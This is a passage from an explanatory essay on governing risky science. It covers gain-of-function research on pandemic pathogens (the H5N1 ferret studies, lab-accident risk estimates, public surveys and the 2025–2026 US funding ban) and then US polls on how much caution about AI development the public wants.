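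The two views can be reconciled. The scientists were right to raise the alarm and well qualified to design the precautions, but that did not give them the authority to decide how much risk Cambridge residents should bear. When the residents insisted on deciding that for themselves, they kept most of the scientists' rules. The city's safety committee still reviews genetic research, including experiments with newer gene-editing tools.

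In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar for an anniversary conference called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. It covered several subjects that the first meeting had left out, including biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. It also covered artificial intelligence, and the organisers invited historians, artists and critics of the industry as well as biologists. Kosmehl (2025), a campaigner with the group Save Our Seeds, attended on a grant as one of 50 "Next Generation Leaders", hoping to learn how scientists now planned to take responsibility for the risks of their work. A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes agricultural biotechnology, was one of only a few Africans there, although nearly a fifth of the people an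 engineered pandemic would threaten live in Africa.

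## Gain-of-function research and the disputed benefit

Recombinant DNA produced an approved medicine eight years after scientists halted the riskiest experiments. Gain-of-function research has had no comparable success to settle the argument about it. The term here means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful to people, although biologists also use it for many harmless experiments that give an organism a new trait. Supporters hope the research will help prevent a pandemic, while critics fear it will start one. The benefit is as diffuse as the risk, because nobody can name the people the research might save or kill.

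### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people. Between 2003 and May 2017, the World Health Organization (WHO) recorded 859 human cases and 453 deaths (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017, *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*). The true death rate may be lower, because doctors are more likely to miss mild cases. Most patients had caught the virus from birds, and it did not spread easily from person to person. Virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so.

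In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 flu virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Their results suggested that H5N1 might one day start a human pandemic naturally. The work also created viruses in two laboratories that might start a pandemic if they escaped.

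The teams' plans to publish set off a dispute. *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research* (MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues, 2020) recounts it before reporting a survey on the subject. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, wanted the papers to leave out details that could help someone make the virus. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such experiments. Molecular biologists had also paused their work before Asilomar, but unlike the flu researchers, they stopped before doing the experiments that worried them. The board eventually changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.

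In October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017.

### What the experiments are supposed to achieve

The most direct claim is that gain-of-function research improves surveillance. If scientists know which mutations help H5N1 spread between mammals, they can look for those mutations in samples from birds and patients and respond before a pandemic begins.

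The best example so far is a 2013 outbreak in Cambodia that infected 26 people and killed 14. Investigators from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that many of the patients had strains with some of the same mutations as the laboratory virus. The WHO then coordinated work on a candidate vaccine, and the rapid response may have brought a finished vaccine at least a month closer. Adam and colleagues report this even though they conclude that the expected benefits of the research "have yet to materialize".

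A month could save many lives in a real pandemic. But in Cambodia the virus was not spreading between people, and the mutations had arisen inside the patients after infection. The alarm was false, though it was reasonable to act on it. Adam and colleagues add that a matched vaccine takes at least three to six months to roll out, which would have been too late to affect the peak of an epidemic.

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) questions whether surveillance is good enough to make use of the mutations that gain-of-function experiments identify. Countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu between 2008 and 2013, almost all of them H5N1. Over the same period, the main US database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were over eight months old when they became public.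 The mutations are also an unreliable guide, since those that helped some strains of H5N1 spread between mammals had no such effect in others.

Lipsitch and Galvani also doubted that governments would act on a warning. By 2014 another bird flu virus, H7N9, had infected people and been shown to spread through the air between ferrets without any engineering, yet most live bird markets in China stayed open. However, money and political will could fix slow databases and reluctant governments, and a list of dangerous mutations would then be more useful. The mutations' unreliability as warning signs is a more serious objection, because faster surveillance would not fix it.

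Supporters also say that the research could let manufacturers prepare and stockpile a vaccine against a dangerous strain before it appeared in nature. Vaccine developers have replied that they made many, perhaps all, of their existing vaccines without detailed knowledge of how the germ spreads. A bird virus might adapt to people by many genetic routes, and an experiment explores only a few. The stockpile would therefore protect people only if a virus close to the laboratory's emerged in nature. Lipsitch and Galvani would rather spend the money on a universal flu vaccine, which would work against many strains.

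### Whether a safer experiment would do

Much of the disagreement is about what a safer alternative has to replace. Lipsitch and Galvani start from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for research on human subjects that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The code requires that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and that the results be "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". It protects people who take part in experiments, but Lipsitch and Galvani argue that its principles apply even more strongly to research that could endanger the public.

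The US health department had already adopted a version of the second rule for H5N1 and H7N9. It would fund an experiment only if no safer method could answer the same scientific question. Lipsitch and Galvani proposed asking instead whether a safer method could bring the same benefit to public health. Making the virus and testing it may be the only way to learn which mutations make H5N1 spread between ferrets, but there are many other ways to reduce flu deaths, including faster vaccine production, studies of single viral proteins that cannot infect anyone, and experiments with seasonal strains to which most people already have some immunity.

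The same consideration lowered the cutoffs in the economic models, but it does not eliminate the case for the riskier work. Lipsitch and Galvani accept that fully understanding how flu spreads will eventually require experiments on whole viruses. The safer methods may not produce the expected benefits either. A universal flu vaccine, for example, was still in trials when the two researchers recommended it.

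### The virologists' answer

In 2023, 156 virologists led by Felicia Goodrum published a defence of their field in three journals of the American Society for Microbiology. Bahry (2023) summarised their case in a reply, *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*. Goodrum and colleagues pointed out that gain-of-function methods, in the broad sense, had led to approved products such as the Covid-19 vaccines that use a modified adenovirus. They argued that the ferret experiments, and a similar one with a bat coronavirus, had established that these viruses threaten people. They wanted scientific experts, rather than legislators, to decide on safety policy.

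Bahry called the vaccines a red herring. The modified adenovirus cannot reproduce, so nobody had worried that it would cause a pandemic. Goodrum and colleagues' list did include experiments that created or strengthened a potential pandemic virus, but none of those had led to an FDA-approved product.

Bahry is right about the vaccines, but FDA approval is a poor test of the other claimed benefits. The agency does not approve warnings about dangerous viruses, and a discovery about how viruses spread might help a vaccine designer 20 years later without appearing on any label. Bahry accepts this and considers basic knowledge the main real benefit of the research. PCR, the method of copying DNA behind many Covid tests, became practical because scientists had discovered the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* for unrelated reasons. Bahry asks only that virologists who rely on this argument tell the public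 so. But safe experiments also lead to unexpected discoveries, so the argument supports funding biology in general better than it supports choosing the most dangerous experiments.

In May 2023 the American Academy of Microbiology, part of the same society, held a workshop for supporters and opponents of the research. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, report that the participants reached five conclusions:

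- Research on infectious agents is necessary for monitoring, treating and preventing disease.
- Experiments of the disputed kind are a very small part of biology, but they raise legitimate concerns about accidents and misuse.
- Scientists should define clearly which research is of concern.
- Laboratories should have common standards for safety, training and reporting.
- Scientists should involve the public and policymakers more, and be more open about risks and rewards.

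One participant said that everyone agreed on more than 90 percent of the issues. The controversy was over the rest, and none of the five conclusions indicates whether another ferret experiment should go ahead. Casadevall and colleagues attributed the remaining disagreement to personal values, since scientists can only estimate the risks and often cannot foresee the benefits. Casadevall and Imperiale had signed the virologists' defence a few months earlier.

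Differences in values explain only part of the disagreement over gain-of-function research. Two people who agreed completely about the value of a life would still disagree about these experiments if one expected a laboratory pandemic within a few thousand years and the other expected none before the end of the universe. Two groups of scientists have published estimates about that far apart.

### From a thousand years to 33 billion

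*Gain-of-Function Research*, a study of the field's ethics, quotes Daniel Rozell's comparison of two risk estimates. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work in one laboratory carries a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier used the same accident data to calculate that his own research would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years.

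The higher estimate can be reconstructed from Lipsitch and Galvani's figures. In the United States, laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, have about two accidental staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. Modeled estimates of the chance that a single flu infection would start an outbreak range from 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a yearly chance of starting an outbreak of between 1 in 10,000 and roughly 1 in 1,000. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of at least one infection would be 18 percent, and the chance of an outbreak would be roughly 1 to 11 percent.

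Fouchier's estimate is lower by a factor of 3 million to 33 million. Uncertainty about the chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak cannot explain this gap, because that chance ranges from 5 to 60 percent, which is only a factor of 12. The possible death tolls differ by a factor of 700, but they affect how bad a pandemic would be, not how often one would occur. Nearly all of the gap comes from how much the special precautions in Fouchier's laboratory reduce the risk.

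The precautions have to reduce the risk 3.3 million times to bring it from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 33 billion. Three safeguards, such as vaccinating staff, treating anyone exposed and isolating them, could do this if each failed only once in 150 times and they failed independently. But a worker who didn't notice an exposure would get neither treatment nor isolation. If all three safeguards failed together in 1 accident out of 1,000, the precautions could reduce the risk at most 1,000 times, to about one pandemic in 10 million years. That would be 3,300 times more often than Fouchier calculated, though still very rare.

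No laboratory's record is long enough to check such figures. Someone who thought Fouchier's estimate was almost certainly right, and gave the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures only a 1 percent chance of being correct, would estimate an average risk of about one in a million a year, 33,000 times Fouchier's figure.

The higher estimate has weaknesses too. It applies the average record of many laboratories, working with many germs, to a few that take unusual care. But Fouchier's figure, even if correct, covers only his own laboratory. Other laboratories can repeat a published experiment, and some of them will take less care.

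The record of real laboratory accidents is a poor guide to the risk from flu. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infected worker, and none of the eleven died or infected anyone else. But with so few infections, the chance of spread could still be as high as 24 percent each time. Many of the germs on the government's list, such as anthrax, also hardly pass between people at all. One laboratory accident may already have caused a worldwide epidemic. Lipsitch and Galvani note that many scientists trace the H1N1 flu strain that appeared in 1977, and circulated until 2009, to a laboratory.

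### A commissioned study and its missing half

During the funding pause, the US government paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm estimated in its 2016 report that the probability of an accident in the United States causing a global pandemic was 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year, and that deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk. The article multiplies this probability by eight to cover accidents and misuse worldwide, assuming that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States.

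| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic each year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Accidents in one laboratory | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Gryphon | Accidents in all US laboratories doing this research | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Accidents and misuse worldwide | 1 in 6,250 to 1 in 125 |
| Fouchier | Accidents in Fouchier's own bird flu research | 1 in 33 billion |

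Gryphon estimated that an escaped natural flu virus could kill 4 million to 80 million people. If a pandemic from this research killed a similar number, the worldwide estimate would imply an average of 640 to 640,000 deaths a year.

The research would have to save at least that many lives to be worth the risk on a simple count of deaths. Adam and colleagues estimate that the flu pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 killed about 46 million people, or about 460,000 a year averaged over a century. The research would have to prevent 0.14 percent of those deaths at the bottom of the risk range, which seems a modest requirement, and 139 percent at the top, which is impossible. If it prevented 1 percent, it would save 4,600 lives a year, and the highest acceptable annual risk of a laboratory pandemic that killed 40 million people would be about 1 in 8,700.

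Nobody knows whether the true share is 1 percent, 10 percent or zero. Scientists can start estimating the risk from accident reports, but they have only cases like Cambodia for estimating the benefit. Adam and colleagues describe both the American study and a European one as inconclusive.

The government ended the pause in December 2017 without a conclusive answer on whether the benefits justified the risks. Its new framework left that comparison to a panel of health department officials, who reviewed each proposal likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. They had to judge that the proposal's potential benefits justified its risks and that no equally effective but safer method could answer the research question.

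### What the public thought in 2017

In the same year, MacIntyre and colleagues carried out what they believe was the first survey of the general public on this research. They asked about dual-use research of concern, which aims to do good but could cause serious harm by accident or misuse. Their main example was engineering flu viruses. A survey company recruited 604 adults from an online panel. The researchers excluded 52 who worked in medical research, infectious disease research or law enforcement, which left 278 Americans and 274 Australians.

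Before reading anything, 77 percent of respondents were unaware of gain-of-function research. About 36 percent thought its possible benefits outweighed the risk, and half thought engineered viruses might threaten their own health. Sixty-three percent rated the risk of an accident leading to an epidemic as moderate or higher.

Participants then read background information and case studies in several stages and answered the same questions again. Most of the answers became more negative.

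| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering flu viruses is unacceptable | 28% | 44% |
| Not confident that laboratories store engineered viruses securely | 35% | 52% |
| Engineered organisms may threaten my health | 49% | 55% |
| High or very high risk of a laboratory accident | 29% | 42% |
| High or very high risk of bioterrorism | 34% | 44% |

Two-thirds of the participants gave the same answer about acceptability both times. Based on the published numbers, most of the new opponents had been unsure at first. Of the 198 people who were initially unsure, 73 later called the research unacceptable and 19 called it acceptable. Another 36 new opponents came from the 200 who had initially accepted it. The share of the sample who found the research acceptable fell from 36 percent to between 26 and 30 percent.

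So the information mainly moved unsure people to opposition, and changed the minds of fewer supporters. Opponents were a majority at the start only if the unsure are counted among them, so MacIntyre and colleagues obscure this shift when they write that most people found engineering pathogens unacceptable from the start.

Men had about 1.8 times the odds of women of finding the research acceptable, and older people were slightly less accepting than younger ones. After reading the material, people with more education rated the risks of accidents and bioterrorism lower. Americans and Australians differed little on acceptability, though their governments had taken quite different approaches. Only 13 percent of Americans and 4 percent of Australians found do-it-yourself biology laboratories acceptable.

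The survey had no control group that answered the questions twice without reading anything, and some people might have become more worried simply from answering repeated questions about epidemics and bioterrorism. The choice of reading matters even more. MacIntyre and colleagues describe theirs as factual and non-partisan, but case studies in biosecurity tend to be about things that went wrong, and a case study of the response in Cambodia might have moved people the other way. MacIntyre and Adam had also argued in print, in the year of the survey, that the benefits did not justify the risks. MacIntyre and colleagues acknowledge that the framing may have introduced bias. A deliberative poll guards against these problems with a balanced briefing and a comparison sample.

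The participants were also never told how likely a laboratory pandemic was or how many lives the research might save, and experts could not have told them. Their answers therefore show a general attitude but not how much risk they would accept. The 36 percent reported as thinking the benefits outweighed the risk may not have compared the two. That figure represents 200 people, the same number who called the research acceptable, so the article may be describing one answer in two ways.

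### After Covid-19

Three years after the survey, the Covid-19 pandemic had reached almost all of its participants. The disease had killed more than six million people by early 2023, according to Bahry, who considers both a natural origin and a laboratory accident plausible. The virus first appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading coronavirus research laboratory that had received American money.

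Whatever its origin, the pandemic showed people the kind of disaster that critics of the research had described. The idea of a laboratory leak also gave them a specific place, a possible culprit and a motive for hiding the truth, which most diffuse risks lack. It gave people more reason for dread, too, because a leak would mean that scientists had imposed the danger on everyone else.

Scientists made the dispute worse by trying to settle it early. In February 2020 a group of them condemned suggestions of a laboratory origin as conspiracy theories in *The Lancet*, and a month later another group wrote in *Nature Medicine* that no laboratory scenario was plausible. For a time Facebook removed posts claiming that someone had engineered the virus. The mood changed only in spring 2021, when the head of the WHO criticised his organisation's joint study with China for dismissing a laboratory origin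 too quickly, and a group of prominent scientists called for a proper investigation. Bahry argues that this episode greatly harmed public trust, and that virologists made the harm worse in their 2023 defence by denying that most of them had ever been closed-minded.

A person's belief about the origin of Covid-19 can affect how they judge both the risks and the benefits of gain-of-function research. Someone who blames a laboratory has reason to think that accidents are more likely and will probably also doubt that the research protects anyone, while someone who blames wild animals sees a natural threat that virologists should study. Evidence about one outbreak should have less influence than this on either judgement. A proven leak from Wuhan would leave open whether the ferret experiments help with surveillance, and a proven natural origin would not make laboratories safer.

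In May 2026 the polling firm Rasmussen Reports asked 1,060 likely US voters how familiar they were with gain-of-function research. Fifteen percent said they were very familiar with it, 23 percent said somewhat familiar, and 55 percent said not very or not at all familiar (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2026). In the 2017 survey, 27 percent of American respondents were aware of dual-use research. Awareness may have grown since then, but the two surveys used different terms and samples.

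Rasmussen then defined the research and asked whether Anthony Fauci, who directed the US institute for infectious diseases during the pandemic, had told the truth about the government's funding of it. Thirty-six percent said yes and 43 percent said no. So 79 percent had an opinion about Fauci's honesty, twice the share who felt even somewhat familiar with the research. Many of them were presumably relying on their existing views of Fauci or the government.

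In the same poll, 63 percent thought it likely that some US officials had helped to cover up "China's role in the COVID-19 pandemic", a phrase that presupposes China had a role. The pollsters did not ask whether the research should continue or what benefits it might have, and their published totals are not broken down by party. The partisanship is easiest to see among politicians and in the press. When President Trump restricted the research in 2025, he blamed the Biden administration by name in the order, and Fierce Biotech rejected the order's premise in the headline *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*.

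### From review to prohibition

The Biden administration had published a broader set of rules in May 2024, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. They combined oversight of dual-use research with oversight of pathogens that scientists had made more capable of causing a pandemic. On May 5, 2025, Trump signed an executive order to replace them. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and in other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. It gave officials 120 days to write that policy and asserted that Covid-19 had "revealed the risk of such practices".

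The NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. It later suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden global catastrophe, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. But it kills more than a million people a year, so the benefit of studying it is far more concrete than that of the ferret experiments. The order's definition covered work that makes a germ resistant to treatment, and scientists who develop antibiotics often grow resistant bacteria to learn how a drug might fail.

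The U.S. government released the new policy on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late. In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, more transmissible, able to infect new hosts or resistant to vaccines and drugs, and bringing back an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

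A single independent body reviews research that might have such an outcome but is not expected to. It must confirm that the experiment does not fall under the ban before an agency can fund it. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The earlier framework let officials approve a dangerous experiment if they thought the benefits were large enough. The new policy states that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research anywhere. Under a ban, officials do not have to compare two unknown quantities each time. But a footnote to the definition of banned research reintroduces the comparison by stating that the benefit of work towards vaccines and treatments "should be weighed" against the possible harm. It does not explain how much benefit would be enough, or whether a large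 benefit could take an experiment out of the banned category.

Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology objected that a ban is itself a risk because it could leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to spend money on safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

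The ban has large gaps. It applies only to federal money, so a company can still pay for the same experiment, although an institution that also receives federal funds must report it. Stopping private research would require new legislation. Scientists may also design new biological agents on computers if no country or organisation on a government list of concern takes part, but the rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor advances that combine biology with artificial intelligence.

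The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to tell universities how to apply it. The projects suspended in 2025 stay on hold until the agencies issue that guidance and the review body exists.

The policy gives the public a small part in these decisions. The review body must include experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics, but it need not include an ordinary citizen. The policy encourages but does not require universities to put local residents on their own review committees, whereas Cambridge began requiring a community member in 1977. MacIntyre and colleagues doubt that one layperson among scientists would feel able to challenge them.

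The NIH has consulted more widely on everyday laboratory safety. It held six regional listening sessions and an online call for comments before proposing, in August 2026, to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar with rules for all biological hazards (NIH (2026)). Attendees choose to come to such sessions, and many work in laboratories. The NIH can learn from them which rules are impractical, but the sessions are a poor way to find out how much risk the rest of the population would accept.

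## What polls say about the speed, safety and benefits of AI

Polls reach people who would never come to a listening session, and pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times since 2023. Large majorities say they want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. How much these answers reveal about the risks people would accept depends on what they thought they would give up by being cautious. In most of the questions, pollsters mentioned no downside to caution, or only a mild one.

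### Caution at no cost

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Sixty-four percent said it was too fast, 8 percent said it was too slow, and most of the rest were content with the current pace. Seventy-six percent of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In an Economist/YouGov poll about four months earlier, 65 percent gave the same answer (YouGov, 2026), so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

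People can think AI is moving too fast for different reasons. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a truck driver from Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. About half thought the same about promoting innovation. Respondents could rate every goal as important because they didn't have to choose between them.

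In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published the same month, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These answers don't show how likely respondents thought extinction was, since a person can be very concerned about a 1 percent chance of it. More respondents worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 percent). The first kind of harm would include a virus that a small group designed with AI's help.

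Quinnipiac also offered respondents four views of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried that it will take jobs.

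Much of the public suspects that AI companies are pursuing both good and bad ends. When CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies were trying to encourage, 71 percent of adults said scientific and medical advancements, and 78 percent said giving the companies more power, so at least 49 percent must have said both. The question was about the companies' motives, so even adults who said scientific and medical advancements may not expect them to happen.

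### Slower progress as the price

Some pollsters do tell respondents that safety rules could slow AI development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Gallup had asked a similar question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that promotes American leadership in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 percent thought the government should keep its safety and data-protection rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11 percent were unsure.

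In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent of respondents wanted companies to take their time with AI and get it right the first time, "even if that delays breakthroughs" (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). The other 23 percent wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that meant making mistakes.

Many respondents may not have seen slower development as a sacrifice. For someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast, the slowdown is a second reason to support safety rules. This may be why support for caution is at least as high in these polls as in polls that mention no downside. Pollsters who want to find out what people would give up for safety have to name something those people value.

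The wording also made caution attractive in other ways. Gallup let respondents choose to "maintain" rules or reduce them, so the cautious answer kept things as they were, which omission bias would favour. Gallup did not ask which rules they wanted to keep. The Axios Harris poll paired the slow option with a promise that companies would get AI right the first time. A slower company might still get it wrong, and a respondent who understood this would find the slow option less appealing.

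The answers by age suggest that few people were thinking about medicine. In Bostrom's model, older people generally gain from an earlier launch. Yet 91 percent of baby boomers, who were in their sixties and seventies, preferred slow development in the Axios Harris poll, compared with 63 percent of millennials. They may have been putting their grandchildren first, but nothing in the question would have reminded them that a delay could deprive them of a treatment. The age pattern also did not hold in the AP-NORC poll a year later, in which people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60.

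### A rival's lead as the price

Many American politicians who oppose strict rules for AI argue that such rules would let China get ahead. Most Americans say they care about this, though most don't say the same about slower development in general. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

In a poll published in May 2024, the research firm Public First asked American adults to choose between staying at the technological frontier by developing new AI systems rapidly and developing AI responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and "letting other countries like China take the lead". *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43 percent chose rapid development and 35 percent chose responsible development, which leaves about 22 percent who chose neither. The report has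 a foreword by the director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, who wants the United States to stay on the frontier.

A Fox News poll in December 2025 seemed to show the reverse. Eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Both polls contrasted care with speed and mentioned China. But in Public First's poll, people who chose responsible development had to accept that China might lead, while the option of speed mentioned no danger. In the Fox poll, China was a reason to choose speed, and the careful option mentioned no drawback.

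The difference in wording probably explains part of the gap. Opinion may also have changed between the two polls, but the evidence is mixed. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, and some of that rise may have come after the Fox News poll. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

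In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters and found that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if this meant potentially giving up the lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even with that tradeoff in the question. The firm had also found a majority for stricter rules in March 2025, when the stated drawback was that American companies would be less competitive.

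This suggests that support for caution doesn't disappear as soon as people hear about China. However, Change Research mentioned only a possible loss of the lead, and voters may find "stricter rules" easier to support than "slowing down". Nobody has repeated Public First's question with the same wording, so we can't tell how much of the change since 2024 is real.

| Poll | What caution would cost, as the question put it | Chose caution | Chose speed |
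|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Nothing | 64% (too fast) | 8% (too slow) |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Nothing directly | About 80% | About 20% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Possibly the lead over China | A majority | A minority |
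| Public First, 2024 | The lead, to countries like China | 35% | 43% |

People who choose speed because of China may be trying to reduce the risk of a disaster. Some of Public First's respondents said that a hostile country with better AI could cripple American systems, or that nobody knew what an irresponsible country would do with it. They disagreed with the cautious respondents about where the danger lay. Medicine hardly came up in the 16 comments that Dupont and colleagues print from people who chose the frontier. Only one, from a woman over 65, mentions saving lives. The researchers picked which comments to print, so this is only a hint about what the others were thinking.

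### Similar questions with different answers

When polls by different firms get different results, there is always some doubt about whether the wording caused the difference. A University of Wisconsin-Madison survey avoids most of this problem because the same people responded to several similar statements. In October 2025 the researchers surveyed 2,519 adults online, with funding from the university and several foundations. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports how many agreed with each statement.

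| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create artificial intelligence" | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| "Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of artificial intelligence" | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |
| "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |

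Respondents were almost evenly split on whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI, but they rejected the statement about a moral obligation by 17 points, even though the first view presumably implies some duty to create AI. The statement about irresponsibility opens with the benefits, while the one about obligation mentions none, and "take advantage of" can sound greedy. "Moral obligation" is also a stronger phrase. An advocate of faster AI could quote the 35.6 percent and an opponent the 43.8 percent, although both figures come from the same people in the same week.

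Eom and colleagues see a slight preference for pursuing AI's potential benefits. That reading is fair if it is based on the half of respondents who denied that creating AI is wrong. The 35.6 percent is weaker support because its lead over those who disagreed is within sampling error. It is also unclear which benefits people had in mind. The survey introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, and mentioned medical research only in its last sentence, so few respondents would have been weighing a cure for lung scarring against an engineered virus.

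How people answer a poll can affect the results as much as how the questions are worded. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. A year later, only 30 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

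Americans had not become less worried in the meantime, and evaluating safety is an easier condition to meet than proving it, so support should have been higher in the later poll. The most likely explanation for the lower support is that the institute's respondents rated each proposal separately, while Quinnipiac's had to pick one of four. Nearly three quarters of the institute's respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development, which is hard to combine with a pause. Many of them would probably have chosen to slow down if they could have only one policy. Campaigners for a pause can truthfully say that most Americans support one, but it may be a second choice for many of those supporters.

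### How the public rates medicine

People view AI more favorably in medicine than in most of its other uses. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026. Respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education, by 64 to 27 percent, and in their daily lives, by 55 to 34 percent. They were almost evenly divided on health care, with 45 percent expecting more harm and 43 percent more good. In a Fox News poll the following month, voters said AI hurts rather than helps privacy, by 63 to 13 percent, and job creation, by 56 to 21 percent (Balara, 2026).

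The even split on health care, despite hopes for AI-designed drugs, may arise because the term can also suggest an insurer's software that refuses a claim or a chatbot that replaces a nurse. In 2025 Quinnipiac University had asked about medical advances instead, and Americans saw benefits there, according to the headline of its *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of the difference may come from the general souring on AI, but people can also welcome a new drug and still dislike the idea of a machine treating them.

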